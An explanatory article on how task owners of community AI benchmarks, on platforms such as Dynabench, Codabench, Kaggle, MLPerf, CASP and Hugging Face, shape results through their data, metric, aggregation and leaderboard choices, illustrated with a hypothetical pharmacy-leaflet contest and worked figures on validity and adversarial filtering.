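# Task owners in community AI benchmarks: how their choices of data, metrics and leaderboard rules affect what is measured

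## Task owners, benchmarks and validity

A benchmark is a shared test that researchers and companies use to compare machine-learning models. In a community benchmark, outsiders enter their models and a public table ranks the results. The people who run such a test are its task owners. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022), a paper about software for setting up benchmarks, describes them as people from the research community who "collect data, make the competition's design decisions, select metrics, and configure the task's leaderboard". Some sites call them organisers or hosts.

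Two task owners who set out to test the same ability can choose different questions, mark the answers differently and rank the same models in different orders, even if neither has made a mistake. Anyone interpreting a score therefore needs to know something about the task owner's decisions.

### The parts of a benchmark

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as a combination of data and a metric that represents a task or ability and that a research community has adopted as a shared basis for comparing methods.

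Suppose a school of pharmacy wants to know how well language models answer questions about the leaflets that come in medicine boxes. The *task* is a relation between inputs and correct outputs. In this case, the input is a leaflet and a question, and the correct output is the words of the leaflet that answer the question. The *dataset* is the set of examples used to test models on the task. The school pays people to write 300 questions, takes another 100 from the records of a pharmacy's telephone line, and attaches a correct answer to each. The *metric* turns a model's answers into a number, here the percentage that exactly match the answer key.

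People often use one name for a task and its best-known dataset, which hides how much results depend on the data. Thrush and colleagues give the example of natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. SNLI, MNLI and ANLI all test this task, but Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) reported in *Dynabench* that the best models of the day could exceed 90% on SNLI and MNLI but not 50% on the later parts of ANLI.

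Two models enter the pharmacy contest. Aster gets 255 of the 300 written questions right (85%) and 50 of the 100 telephone questions (50%). Birch gets 240 written questions right (80%) and 62 telephone questions (62%). Which model ranks first depends on the *aggregation rule*, which combines several results into one ranking. If the school pools all 400 questions, Aster ranks first with 305 right answers to Birch's 302. If it averages the two percentages, Birch ranks first with 71% to Aster's 67.5%. The *leaderboard* then shows the scores and ranks, under rules about what appears and when.

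People other than the task owner also affect the result. A platform administrator runs the site that hosts the contest and decides what the task owner may change. Annotators write the questions and answers, and submitters enter the models. Readers may use the leaderboard to choose a model or to judge how far the field has come. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) treats these readers as consumers with different preferences. An engineer looking for the smallest and fastest model that reaches 80% accuracy, for example, gets little help from a table that ranks by accuracy alone. The Dynaboard leaderboard lets readers change the weight of each metric, but task owners still set the default weights, so a reader who changes nothing sees the owner's ranking.

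### Where the role comes from

Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, trace the role of task owner, which is older than the term, to two Bell Labs researchers, Highleyman and Kamentsky, who collected 1,800 handwritten characters from 50 people around 1960. Highleyman later offered copies to any laboratory that asked. The value of a common test soon became clear when a method whose inventors had reported 78.4% accuracy scored 19.6% on the shared characters. Laboratories used the data as a standard, although Highleyman himself called it an incomplete and temporary one.

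The US government formalised this habit in 1986, when DARPA, its military research agency, began to fund AI again under what became known as the Common Task Framework. The framework combined shared data, fixed measures of success and the National Institute of Standards and Technology as a "neutral" evaluator. Raji and colleagues list a scoring referee among its basic elements. Research shared tasks, in which many teams work on one problem and compare results at a workshop, follow the same pattern. SemEval, a long-running series of language tasks, asks the organisers of its 2027 tasks to supply the data, check that annotators agree, provide a scoring program and a baseline system, and manage the submissions. Outside experts first review each task proposal.

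Companies became task owners with their own aims. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for a model that predicted film ratings 10% more accurately than its own, and kept back a private test set so that nobody could tailor a model to it. A team won in 2009 with a combination of 104 algorithms. Netflix never used it, because the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work and the company had meanwhile moved into streaming, where it could watch what customers did and relied less on their ratings. The contest measured how well models predicted ratings, which by then was of little use to Netflix. Hosted data-science contests have since made the task owner's role routine. Google's instructions for hosts on Kaggle, its contest site, cover the choice of metric, the answer file, the division of test data into public and private parts, and the daily limit on each team's submissions.

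The word "owner" came into use with Dynabench, a platform that Facebook launched in September 2020. Its distinctive feature was a model in the loop, which answered while people wrote test examples so that they could look for inputs it got wrong. The platform opened with natural language inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) announced that researchers from universities including UNC–Chapel Hill, UCL and Stanford would each be the "owner" of a task, while Facebook would fund the annotators.

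### What a score supports

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, ask whether the inference someone draws from a score is valid, rather than whether the benchmark itself is. They follow the measurement theorist Michael Kane, for whom validity belongs to the interpretation of a test result. Aster's 305 right answers are excellent evidence that Aster matched the key more often than Birch on these 400 questions, but they may be poor evidence for the broader claim that Aster understands medical text.

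Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general pattern as

M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, I for the inference, and A for the further assumptions that have to hold before I follows. Larger claims need more assumptions. For a task owner, it helps to ask separately whether a score is accurate for this test set, whether it carries over to other data, and whether it reflects the ability that the benchmark names. One bad decision can spoil the answer to any of these and leave the others alone.

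**Accuracy on the test set.** Say the school saves money by having one annotator write each answer, with no second check, and 20 of the 400 answers in the key are wrong. A model that answers every question correctly then scores 95%, and a model that repeats the annotator's misreadings gains marks for them. Exact matching can also reject correct answers. If the key has "two tablets" and a model returns "two tablets a day", the model gets no marks. A pharmacist could find all of these faults by carefully checking the model's answers against the leaflets, without any new data.

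**Carry-over to other data.** The school does not much care about these 400 questions. It cares about the next one a patient asks. What the contest yields directly is the average error on the test set,

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where f is the model, n the number of test examples, xᵢ an input, yᵢ its correct output, and ℓ the metric, here written as an error: 0 for a match and 1 for a miss. What the school wants is the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average the model would show over endless new examples from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka call the step from one to the other *generalization*, and give conditions that together are enough for it:

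- the test data are independent of the models, so that nobody has, for instance, trained on them;
- the examples are independent draws from a single distribution;
- there are enough of them.

Weaker conditions are sometimes enough, but they widen the error margins. Sample size alone limits what the school can claim. With about 76% right on 400 questions, the standard error is √(0.76 × 0.24 / 400), or roughly 2 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 4 points either way. Aster's lead in the pooled ranking was three questions, less than one point. If the school also posts the questions and answers online before the contest closes, independence is lost too, and a high score may show only that a model had access to the answers.

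A benchmark can meet all these conditions and still fail in a subtler way. If the school took every leaflet from one manufacturer, which always prints the maximum dose in the same place, a model could learn where to look and do well on new leaflets from that firm, but fail on leaflets from others. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the step to other relevant tests as a separate inference, *extrapolation*, which needs evidence that performance holds up across related problems and data, and that scores under one metric are informative about scores under others. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the real example of benchmarks that reuse questions from a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so good results would not predict how well a language model handles larger numbers.

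A benchmark's ranking of models can hold on new data even when their scores do not. Freiesleben and Zezulka's main example is ImageNet, the photograph-labelling benchmark that dominated computer vision in the 2010s. When other researchers rebuilt its test set using the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their order stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is ahead better than claims about how often a model will err elsewhere. Some task owners cannot rely on the ranking either. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which compared 160 models for predicting outcomes in the lives of 15-year-olds, resampling the test data changed the winner on school grades more than half the time.

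**The leaderboard's name.** Suppose the school gets all of this right and calls its leaderboard "Medical Language Understanding". Every correct answer in the contest is a run of words copied from a leaflet. Real patients also ask questions the leaflet does not answer, and the correct response is then to say so. The contest never tests this. The 400 questions are sound, but the title describes a broader ability than they measure.

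Freiesleben and Zezulka call this last step *conceptualization*. It requires that the problem captures the essential aspects of the task, that the data represent the task adequately, and that the metric reflects what success at it means. ImageNet's metric was a reasonable choice, but it strains the last requirement. Each photograph has one official label, although by one estimate about a fifth could plausibly take several. To compensate, the organisers let a model make five guesses and gave full credit if the official label was among them. A model therefore gets full credit for a picture of a miniature schnauzer even if its guesses are "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan".

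Dynabench's first question-answering task had the same limitation as the pharmacy contest because it also asked models to copy a span of text. Kiela and colleagues said they did not consider this format representative even of question answering about a given passage, and planned to add unanswerable and yes/no questions. Raji and colleagues go further, arguing that no benchmark can stand for something as broad as "language understanding", because any dataset is finite and reflects what its makers had available. Their objection applies most strongly to broad names. They accept that benchmarks suit narrowly defined tasks such as speech recognition, where one can check the test against the practical task. The claim "finds answers in medicine leaflets" is similarly narrow.

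For abilities such as reasoning, some researchers doubt that Kane's approach is enough. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) objects that the approach offers little help in working out what the ability is. The paper favours a nomological network, a theory of how the ability relates to other abilities and to observable behaviour. The two sides partly agree, since Freiesleben and Zezulka also want a theory of the ability before anyone infers it from a score, along with test data that sample the behaviour the theory ties to it. Their framework leaves room for such a theory but does not supply one. They add that decades of research on human cognition show that these demands are much easier to state than to meet.

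As Freiesleben and Zezulka observe, most scientists who draw conclusions from a benchmark did not build it, so they do not control many of the conditions their conclusions rest on. They depend on the task owner to design the benchmark for the inferences people will want to make and to explain the design choices, but many owners explain little. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models from leading conferences and found that 78.2% included a definition of what they were meant to measure, though nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% came with some evidence of construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is said to measure.

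## Who decides what on community benchmark platforms

Ustyuzhanin and Carlens (2024) report in *Competition platforms* that 317 of the 367 machine-learning contests in 2023 with a conference affiliation or more than $1,000 in prizes ran on a third-party platform. The organisers and the platform divide the work of framing the problem, preparing data, finding participants, publishing rules, scoring entries and sharing the results.

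This division can change who wins. In the pharmacy contest, Aster and Birch swap places when the school changes its aggregation rule. The school could not choose the rule on a platform with a single built-in one, but it chooses alone if the platform runs whatever scoring code it uploads, and perhaps nobody else reads that code.

The table compares six arrangements. Dynabench, Codabench and Kaggle host benchmarks that other people design. MLPerf is a set of tests that measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models, and CASP is a contest to predict the three-dimensional structures of proteins. Hugging Face runs the Hub, a public store of models and datasets where dataset owners can attach a leaderboard to their dataset.

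| | Who admits a task | Who supplies test data | Who sets metric and ranking | Who produces the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynabench (2022) | Platform administrator | Task owner, with annotators | Task owner, from a menu with one aggregation rule | Platform's server or the task owner's |
| Codabench | Any user can open one | Task owner | Task owner, who writes the scoring program | Platform for small jobs, task owner's machines for large ones |
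| Kaggle | Kaggle, or any user for a free contest | Host | Host, within Kaggle's limits | Kaggle |
| MLPerf | Working group | Working group | Working group, which includes submitters | Submitters, on their own systems |
| CASP | Organisers | Laboratories with unpublished structures | Independent assessors | Organisers compute measures, assessors judge |
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face, through an allow-list | Task owner | Task owner | Anyone who tests a model and reports a score |

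### Setting up a task on Dynabench

In Dynabench's first year, every new task took months of programming and close work with the platform's own team. Dynatask, which Facebook AI (2021) opened to all researchers that September, reduced this to a form and a short settings file. The procedure ran as follows:

1. The prospective owner fills out a "Request new task" form with a short written proposal.
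2. A platform administrator approves or refuses it.
3. The owner receives a page for the task and a dashboard to control it, and submits the settings file.
4. Dynabench generates the web pages where annotators write and check examples, and begins to host and score models.
5. The owner uploads baseline models or asks other people to submit some.
6. If the owner wants harder data, annotators write a new round of examples against a model in the loop. The owner can then put better models in the loop and repeat the process.

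In 2022, Thrush and colleagues were still working out how to decide on proposals for Dynabench tasks. They had talked to each proposer first, and intended to accept everything except spam. Any user could also duplicate an existing task. This openness allowed tasks with different designs to coexist. For example, groups from Oxford, the Alan Turing Institute, Sheffield and Facebook ran several hate speech projects, whose methods included collecting examples meant to fool a model, collecting hateful messages that used emoji, and testing models on altered text. However, a task could appear on Dynabench without anyone having examined its data or metric.

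The settings file uses YAML, a plain-text format of names and values, and an owner could write one in minutes. The owner first chooses the types of input and output from a list: free text, a passage selected from a text, one or more labels, probabilities, or an image. The pharmacy school would enter each leaflet and question as text and make the answer a selected passage, which would rule out "the leaflet does not say" as an answer before anyone had written a question.

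The file also sets up the leaderboard. For a question-answering task, the relevant lines look like this:

```
aggregation_metric:
  type: dynascore
perf_metric:
  type: squad_f1
  reference_name: answer
delta_metrics:
  - type: fairness
  - type: robustness
```

The metric `squad_f1` gives partial credit for words that a model's answer shares with the reference answer, and the last two lines add scores for fairness and robustness. Owners could choose other performance metrics, such as accuracy or BLEU, a common translation metric. They had less say over the ranking. In principle they could select or propose an aggregation rule, but the platform supported only Dynascore, which combines metrics and datasets using a set of weights.

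Dynabench also measured every model's speed and memory use, whether or not the file specified them. These measurements mean little on their own. On Thrush and colleagues' example leaderboard, one entry answered every question by returning the whole passage. It processed 89.8 examples a second, compared with 2.27 for the top-ranked model, and had the best fairness score of the ten entries shown, but its F1 was only 5.99 out of 100.

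Task owners also choose how to determine whether a model in the loop is wrong. They can require an exact match with the annotator's answer, set a threshold for shared words, or ask the annotator whether the model was right. This choice affects which examples count as model errors. Under exact matching, an annotator could "fool" a model that answered "two tablets a day" when the key had "two tablets". If the annotator decides, the person trying to beat the model also judges whether the attempt worked. Owners could have other annotators check the examples, and the platform reported a verified error rate for the models.

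The owner kept a good deal of control after the launch, and could:

- start new rounds of data collection with different source texts and different models
- change the instructions to annotators at any time
- decide whether annotators should also check examples that had not fooled the model
- set how much agreement among checkers an example needed
- open or close the task to submitted models
- add test datasets, which the platform then ran on every model already uploaded
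- download the record of each model's answers, and let other users download it too.

Some of these changes could alter what a score means without changing the task's name. For example, if the school told its annotators halfway through a round to stop asking about dosage, the finished dataset would mix questions written under two sets of instructions. Adding a dataset would at least affect all the uploaded models in the same way. Submitters who can see the answer records can find their models' mistakes more easily, but they also learn more about the test.

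Task owners on Dynabench had to find and pay their own annotators. Facebook had funded annotation for the first tasks, but the platform could not grow if Facebook paid for every task. Owners who needed help with hiring and payment could run a copy of Dynabench on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Most owners relied on Dynabench's central server for scoring, but an owner could set up a separate one through an Amazon cloud account. Whoever ran such a server could take models down to stay within a budget. This spread the costs, but the amount of data, the number of checks and the models available for comparison could then depend on what an owner could afford.

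By the time of the 2022 paper, Dynabench had hosted 24 tasks, some private, with 191 datasets and 589 model uploads. Its 5,595 annotators had written 559,229 examples over 38 rounds of collection. The platform had recorded only 436,922 checks, so more than a fifth of the examples may never have been checked. Some owners never used the annotation tools. For example, the organisers of a translation contest with more than 10,000 language pairs wanted only the leaderboard, model uploads and automatic scoring.

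### Dynabench and DataPerf under MLCommons

Dynabench later moved from Meta to MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of companies and academics that also runs MLPerf. The original code repository of Kiela and colleagues now directs developers there. MLCommons formed a working group to develop the platform and planned to use it for a new set of contests called DataPerf. Dynabench had over 1,800 registered users by then.

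DataPerf reverses the usual contest by having the task owner fix the model while submitters compete to supply better training data or a better method of selecting it. The project began with a competition to improve a dataset of handwritten Roman numerals. Mazumder, Banbury and colleagues (2022) report in *DataPerf* that participants raised the fixed model's accuracy from 64.4% to 85.8% by changing only the data.

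The DataPerf working group had more influence over which benchmarks existed than Dynabench's administrators did. It picked the first five from a set of proposals, partly to cover neglected stages of data preparation and partly to test what the platform could host. This gave the suite a coherent plan, but the group could pass over a good proposal because it resembled another or didn't test anything new on the platform. Once the group accepted a benchmark, its designers had more freedom than earlier Dynabench task owners. New software let them run their own evaluation code and show the results on Dynabench's leaderboards, so they were no longer limited to the platform's menu of metrics.

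Mazumder and colleagues' speech benchmark shows how much one design decision can matter. Submitters choose recordings to train a small model that recognises spoken words, and the owners set up separate leaderboards for training sets of up to 25 and up to 60 recordings. For English, two baseline methods scored 0.32 and 0.49 at the smaller limit, and 0.41 and 0.49 at the larger, on a scale from 0 to 1. The same method won both times, but its lead fell from 0.17 to 0.08. If the owners had published only one leaderboard, readers would have formed a rather different idea of how much the choice of method matters.

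MLCommons later brought Dynabench and DataPerf into one working group on data-centric machine learning. In July 2025 the group's page, MLCommons' *Data-centric ML*, gave a target of three new Dynabench tasks a year. The group's other goals included a sustainable funding model and "standard processes and decision-making criteria around accepting new challenges", which Dynabench had also lacked in 2022. In September 2026 the consortium's home page, MLCommons' *Better AI for Everyone*, still listed the working group, but its benchmark menu included neither Dynabench nor DataPerf. It is unclear from the menu whether Dynabench still accepts new tasks, and the 2022 procedure may no longer apply, so it would be worth asking the group before starting one.

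### Codabench and the owner's scoring program

Codabench leaves almost all of these decisions to the task owner. Staff at the LISN laboratory in France administer its public site, which is free and lets any user open a benchmark. In *Codabench*, Xu, Escalera and colleagues (2021) define a task as including two programs. The ingestion program gives the test inputs to a submitted model and collects its outputs. The scoring program compares those outputs with the reference answers, which submissions cannot see. The owner supplies both programs and all the data.

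The scoring program can be almost any code. Codabench's documentation mainly requires it to produce a file of numbers whose names match the leaderboard's columns. The pharmacy school could therefore accept "two tablets a day" where Dynabench's exact matching would reject it. The school could also make a mistake that a standard metric would avoid, such as removing the digits from answers before comparing them, so that "2 tablets" matches "3 tablets". Ustyuzhanin and Carlens point out that Codabench offers no help with design or data preparation. Submitters may be the only outsiders able to find a scoring mistake, and the owner decides whether they can see the program.

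The owner's other settings cover much of what submitters and readers experience:

- **Entry.** By default the owner must approve each participant.
- **Submissions.** The owner can limit entries per day and in total, and can choose to start each scoring run by hand.
- **Feedback.** The owner can hide the output of a run, individual columns or the whole leaderboard.
- **Display.** The owner decides whether a participant's latest entry, best entry or several entries appear, and how many decimal places the scores have.

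Codabench rounds scores to two decimal places by default, so a model with 305 right answers out of 400 and a model with 304 both appear with 0.76. Ranking starts from a primary column, which can hold the sum, average, minimum or maximum of other columns. Codabench did not always offer this, and in 2024 Ustyuzhanin and Carlens still recommended its predecessor, CodaLab, to organisers who wanted to rank on a combination of scores. Even on a flexible platform, missing features can limit task owners' choices.

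Computing power is the main practical limit. Codabench provides a shared queue for small jobs, capped at 20 minutes each, and expects organisers whose participants submit code to provide their own machines. An owner with little money can ask participants to run their models themselves and upload the answers, but this gives the owner less control over how the answers are produced. Code submissions let the owner run everything under the same conditions and keep the test inputs private.

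In Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which opened in September 2026, participants wrote programs to predict whether an AI system had answered a benchmark question correctly. The organisers approved each team by email and ran its code on responses that they had never released. They chose the Brier score, the average squared gap between a predicted probability and the actual outcome, and calculated it separately for each AI system. They also required the top ten teams to publish their code to appear in the final ranking. This is a reasonable rule for a research contest, but it means the ranking would leave out a team that predicted well and kept its method secret, so it does not reflect accuracy alone.

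Codabench had 824 public competitions and 48,736 users in January 2026. More than 12 SemEval tasks ran there in 2025. Their organisers had already passed SemEval's outside review, so some benchmarks on Codabench do receive scrutiny despite the freedom the platform allows. That scrutiny has to come from outside Codabench, and readers cannot tell from the leaderboard alone whether a benchmark has received it.

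### Kaggle's limits on hosts

Kaggle keeps more control over its hosts than Codabench does over its task owners. Xu and colleagues, who built Codabench as an alternative, say that organisers on Kaggle and on Tianchi, Alibaba's contest site, lack full flexibility. In return for some of that flexibility, Kaggle's hosts can get advice from its staff on how to frame the problem, split the data and choose a metric. For a company without its own data scientists, this advice could prevent mistakes that would go uncaught on Codabench.

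A host who does not want to pay can open a Community Competition. Ustyuzhanin and Carlens report that these contests have limits on evaluation metrics, participant incentives and visibility. The limits affect who takes part as well as how the host scores entries. Kaggle had over 16 million registered users at the time of their review, and its ranks and rewards give people a reason to compete. If few users notice a free contest, it may attract weaker entries, and its winning score would then be a poor guide to what current methods can do.

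Kaggle has also begun to let users build and publish benchmarks for language models outside the contest format. The user writes the questions and the marking code, and Kaggle provides access to the models. Users can therefore test well-known models directly, without recruiting submitters. To encourage this, Kaggle and DEV, a website for programmers, announced a challenge with $2,500 in prizes for five winners (*Join the Kaggle Benchmarking Challenge*, 2026). Kaggle chooses which models are available, so a model it does not offer will be absent from a benchmark even if it would have come first.

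### Committees in MLPerf and assessors in CASP

MLPerf has no single task owner. In early 2018, according to Google's *From MLPerf to MLCommons* (2020), industry researchers and academics who had published work on benchmarking met to plan an industry standard. Working groups now decide which models the tests use, how accurate a trained model must become before timing stops, and what submitters may change. When MLPerf became part of MLCommons, the consortium told members that its plan required its groups to follow common bylaws and a code of conduct and to keep minutes.

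Chip makers and cloud companies such as NVIDIA sit on these groups and also enter the tests. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026), written by an NVIDIA employee, reported that in November 2026 NVIDIA was the only company whose systems had results on every test in the latest training round. Submitters understand the hardware well enough to spot a rule that nobody could follow or that would reward a useless trick, but they also have a commercial interest in tests that suit their own products. Rivals in the same group can resist a rule that favours one company, and submitters examine one another's results before publication. These checks protect members from each other better than they protect a small firm that cannot spare an engineer for the meetings, or a buyer whose workload no member has proposed as a test.

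CASP, a contest in predicting protein structures, leaves the final judgement to assessors who neither compete in the category they judge nor run the contest. Its organisers have held a round every two years since 1994. They ask laboratories for proteins whose structures are solved or nearly solved but not yet public, and teams predict those structures. The organisers' prediction centre computes standard measures of how closely each prediction matches the actual structure. The assessors then analyse the results, at first without the teams' names, and decide how much weight to give each measure.

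The assessors can notice a scientific success or failure that a standard measure misses, which a fixed scoring program cannot do. But teams know less about how the assessors will rank them. New assessors may also weigh the measures differently, so a team's ranks are not strictly comparable from one round to the next.

### Reported scores on Hugging Face

Hugging Face used to run a central ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, and its own team selected the tests. Hugging Face's *Leaderboards and Evaluations* describes the current system, in which official benchmark datasets have their own leaderboards and users can run others independently. The system began in February 2026 as Community Evals, according to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026). Its main difference from Codabench is that the task owner does not have to score anything.

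To register a benchmark, the owner adds an `eval.yaml` file to the dataset. The platform checks the file's format automatically, and the owner then asks Hugging Face to add the benchmark to an allow-list. One such request, *Add haifan-gong/CTGroundBench to the Benchmark allow-list*, is for a benchmark that tests whether language models can relate written findings from CT scans to measurements in the images. Its owner proposed three leaderboards, the first of which measures accuracy on 500 examples.

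The file can specify the test in detail. Hugging Face's guide to the system, *Evaluation Results*, gives the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions. Its file contains the instructions that each model receives and names OpenAI's o3-mini as the model that marks the answers. People who report a score must give the dataset, the task and a number, but they do not have to show that they followed the file's specifications. The date, a link to the evidence and notes on the set-up, such as whether the model could use tools, are optional. Two scores on the same leaderboard may therefore come from quite different tests.

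Anyone can propose a score for any model, and the score appears with a "community" label while the proposal is open. The model's author can remove a disputed score by closing the proposal. The benchmark's owner can hide a model, which moves lower-ranked models up. These powers help remove mistakes and fabricated results. They also let a model's author remove an accurate but embarrassing score, and let a benchmark owner hide a competitor to their own model. A cautious owner would publish the reason whenever they hide a model.

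Hugging Face gives a "verified" badge to results from runs on its own computing service with a standard testing program. Blanco (2026), in *Leaderboards de IA en Hugging Face*, reports that an audit in October found no verified result among 1,108 rows on 44 official leaderboards. The auditor, VIDRAFT, is a competitor whose FINAL-Bench model ranked first on 11 of them, also without verification. An unverified score may be correct, but readers cannot assume that the same person tested two models in the same way. This matters most when scores are close, as on one of the leaderboards, where first and second place were 0.05 points apart.

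One remedy is for a single team to run all the models. *Evaluating agents on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026) describes doing this for six open models on Physical-Engineering's Last Exam, a Google benchmark with long, multi-step tasks. The whole test ran on Hugging Face's machines, so nobody had to combine scores from six laboratories. Such runs are expensive because a model may take hundreds of steps on one task and the grading can need a second model.

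Another option is to list verified and community scores separately. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, has a page for each, as ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* shows, and holds its prize contests on Kaggle. Readers can see at once which results the foundation vouches for, and outsiders can still publish theirs.

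## Choosing and collecting the test data

The task owner decides where the material comes from, who writes the questions and which ones to keep. The ranking depends on these choices even if one team runs every model under identical conditions.

### Sources, writers and acceptance rules

In the pharmacy contest, Aster did better on the questions from paid writers and Birch on those from the telephone line. A paid writer has the leaflet open and may borrow its wording, which lets a model find the answer by matching words. A patient on the telephone may ask about "feeling woozy" when the leaflet says "dizziness". Both kinds of question fit the contest's name, but they test somewhat different abilities.

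Owners of broad benchmarks have to choose which fields of work to cover. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) explain how they chose the fields for their set of 206 professional tasks. They wanted to track the most advanced models, so they picked the fields where they expect those models to matter most. These include chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, but not government or real estate. They think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy, as some other benchmarks do. They may be right for their purpose, but a city council choosing a model for its planning office would learn little from GDPx.

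The results also depend on who writes the test data and what instructions they are given. Using a different group of annotators can even change which model ranks first. For Dynabench's sentiment task, the owners asked some annotators to invent sentences that would fool a model and others to edit a sentence from a real review. Kiela and colleagues report that the edited sentences were more varied. The owners of the hate speech task hired and trained analysts because they thought the subject too complex for casual online workers. For about half the entries in the later rounds, the analysts also wrote a second version with a small change that reversed the correct label. A model that relies on a few offensive words will tend to get one of the two versions wrong.

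The owner also needs an acceptance rule, which decides whether a proposed question enters the test set. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wanted questions that were simple, relatable and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. One question was how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% of such questions right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across four related prompts. The older benchmark Humanity's Last Exam accepted only expert questions that leading models had failed. The same model can score nearly perfectly on one exam and poorly on the other, largely because the owners wanted different kinds of questions.

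### Collection with a model in the loop

A typical round of data collection on Dynabench ran as follows:

1. The owner chooses the source texts and puts one or more models in the loop.
2. An annotator writes an example, gives the correct answer and tries to make the model fail.
3. The model answers immediately. If it is right, the annotator can try again.
4. If it appears to be wrong, other people check whether the annotator's answer is correct.
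5. Confirmed errors enter the test set. The owner can then train a better model on the new examples and start another round against it.

In an example from Meta AI, an annotator writes a glowing restaurant review that contains the words "to die for" and "It stinks", hoping that the model will take it for a complaint. The people who check the example must agree that the review is positive. Without this check, every mistake by an annotator would count as a mistake by the model.

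The *validated model error rate* summarises a round:

validated model error rate = model errors confirmed by other people / all examples collected

Thrush and colleagues call this the "verified" model error rate. Suppose the school's annotators write 1,000 leaflet questions and the model disagrees with the annotator on 400 of them. If the checkers side with the annotator on 330, the rate is 330 out of 1,000, or 33%. The other 70 disputed questions were ambiguous, or the annotator's answer was wrong.

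Across Dynabench's first four tasks, the rate at which annotators fooled the model ranged from 33.24% for natural language inference to 43.90% for hate speech. Kiela and colleagues warn against comparing these figures, since the tasks used different models and different writing tools. A rate of 33% also doesn't mean that a model gets a third of ordinary inputs wrong, because the annotators were trying to fool it. The rate also depends on the annotators' skill. In the later rounds of ANLI, the inference dataset that Dynabench built on, online workers fooled the model less than one time in ten, but Kiela and colleagues expected expert linguists to do much better. A falling rate can therefore mean that the model has improved or that the annotators have run out of ideas.

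### How filtering treats two equally good models

Suppose models A and B each answer 80% of leaflet questions correctly, and their errors are independent, so B is equally likely to get a question wrong whether or not A does. The school collects 1,000 questions and keeps only the 200 that A fails. A now scores 0%, while B still answers 160 of the 200 correctly, or 80%. The leaderboard shows a gap of 80 points between two equally good models.

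Other acceptance rules give other results:

| Questions kept | Number | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 80% | 80% |
| Those A fails | 200 | 0% | 80% |
| Those at least one of them fails | 360 | 44% | 44% |
| Those both fail | 40 | 0% | 0% |

The last two rules treat A and B alike but are unfair to both. A third model that is also right 80% of the time, with errors independent of theirs, would score 80% on either set and appear far more accurate than A and B.

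Real models often share errors, partly because their developers train them on similar text. If φ is the correlation between A's errors and B's, both models fail on 0.04 + 0.16φ of all questions. A alone fails on 0.2 of them, so B's score on the questions that A fails is

1 − (0.04 + 0.16φ) / 0.2 = 0.8 × (1 − φ)

This gives the 80% above if there is no correlation, 50% if the correlation is 0.375, and 0% if the two models fail on exactly the same questions.

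Correlated errors therefore narrow the false gap between A and B, but they also lower the scores of models that resemble A. Suppose a third model, C, answers only 75% of all questions correctly and its errors are independent of A's. C also scores 75% on the filtered set, while B, whose errors have a correlation of 0.375 with A's, scores 50%. C ranks above B even though B is the better model on the full set. An owner who filters against one company's model may unintentionally lower the rankings of that company's other models and any models trained to imitate them.

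### The dispute over adversarial collection

Supporters of adversarial collection, in which annotators try to make a model fail, point to faults in ordinary test sets. Models could do well on SNLI while ignoring the first of the two sentences they were supposed to compare. In some sets of questions about images, "2" was often the right answer to "how many". An annotator who spots such a shortcut can write examples where it fails. Meta AI compared the method to an oral exam, where a student who has only memorised facts will struggle with unexpected questions. Kiela and colleagues added that a system's worst performance matters more than its average if people will rely on it in critical settings.

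Early results gave some support to adversarial data collection. The best models did far worse on ANLI than on SNLI or MNLI, and GPT-3, a much larger model, did barely better than chance on ANLI when given only a few examples. Replacing part of a model's ordinary training data with the same amount of ANLI data also improved the model, especially when it had little data to learn from. This is good evidence that people can find a model's weaknesses by attacking it and use the results to fix them, but it does not show whether a test made of such examples ranks other models fairly.

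The main objection is that the test measures what is difficult for the model in the loop, as in the example of A and B. Kiela and colleagues accepted that this could happen, that nobody can account for models that do not yet exist, and that the method could produce unnatural questions. In "Beat the AI", an earlier question-answering project, models trained only on adversarial questions got worse at ordinary ones. The two kinds of question evidently differ enough that a score on one is a poor substitute for a score on the other.

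Kiela and colleagues had several replies. Later rounds use newer models, so no single model shapes the whole benchmark. Progress could become circular if new models lost the ability to handle old examples, so the researchers suggested testing on every round, perhaps with more weight on recent ones. Owners can also put several models with different designs in the loop, as in the fourth round of the Dynabench inference task. ANLI's results did not differ dramatically from model to model, which suggests that dependence on one model was not yet a serious problem there. But using several models helps only if they are varied and reasonably good. If they all come from the same family, the owner is still filtering against something close to a single model.

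The most convincing reply is to mix adversarial questions with ordinary ones, preferably ones people asked for their own reasons. "Beat the AI" showed that a model trained on both kinds could handle both. For a test, the owner should also report a separate score for each kind. Otherwise the proportion of adversarial questions will affect which system wins, much as the proportion of telephone questions did for Aster and Birch.

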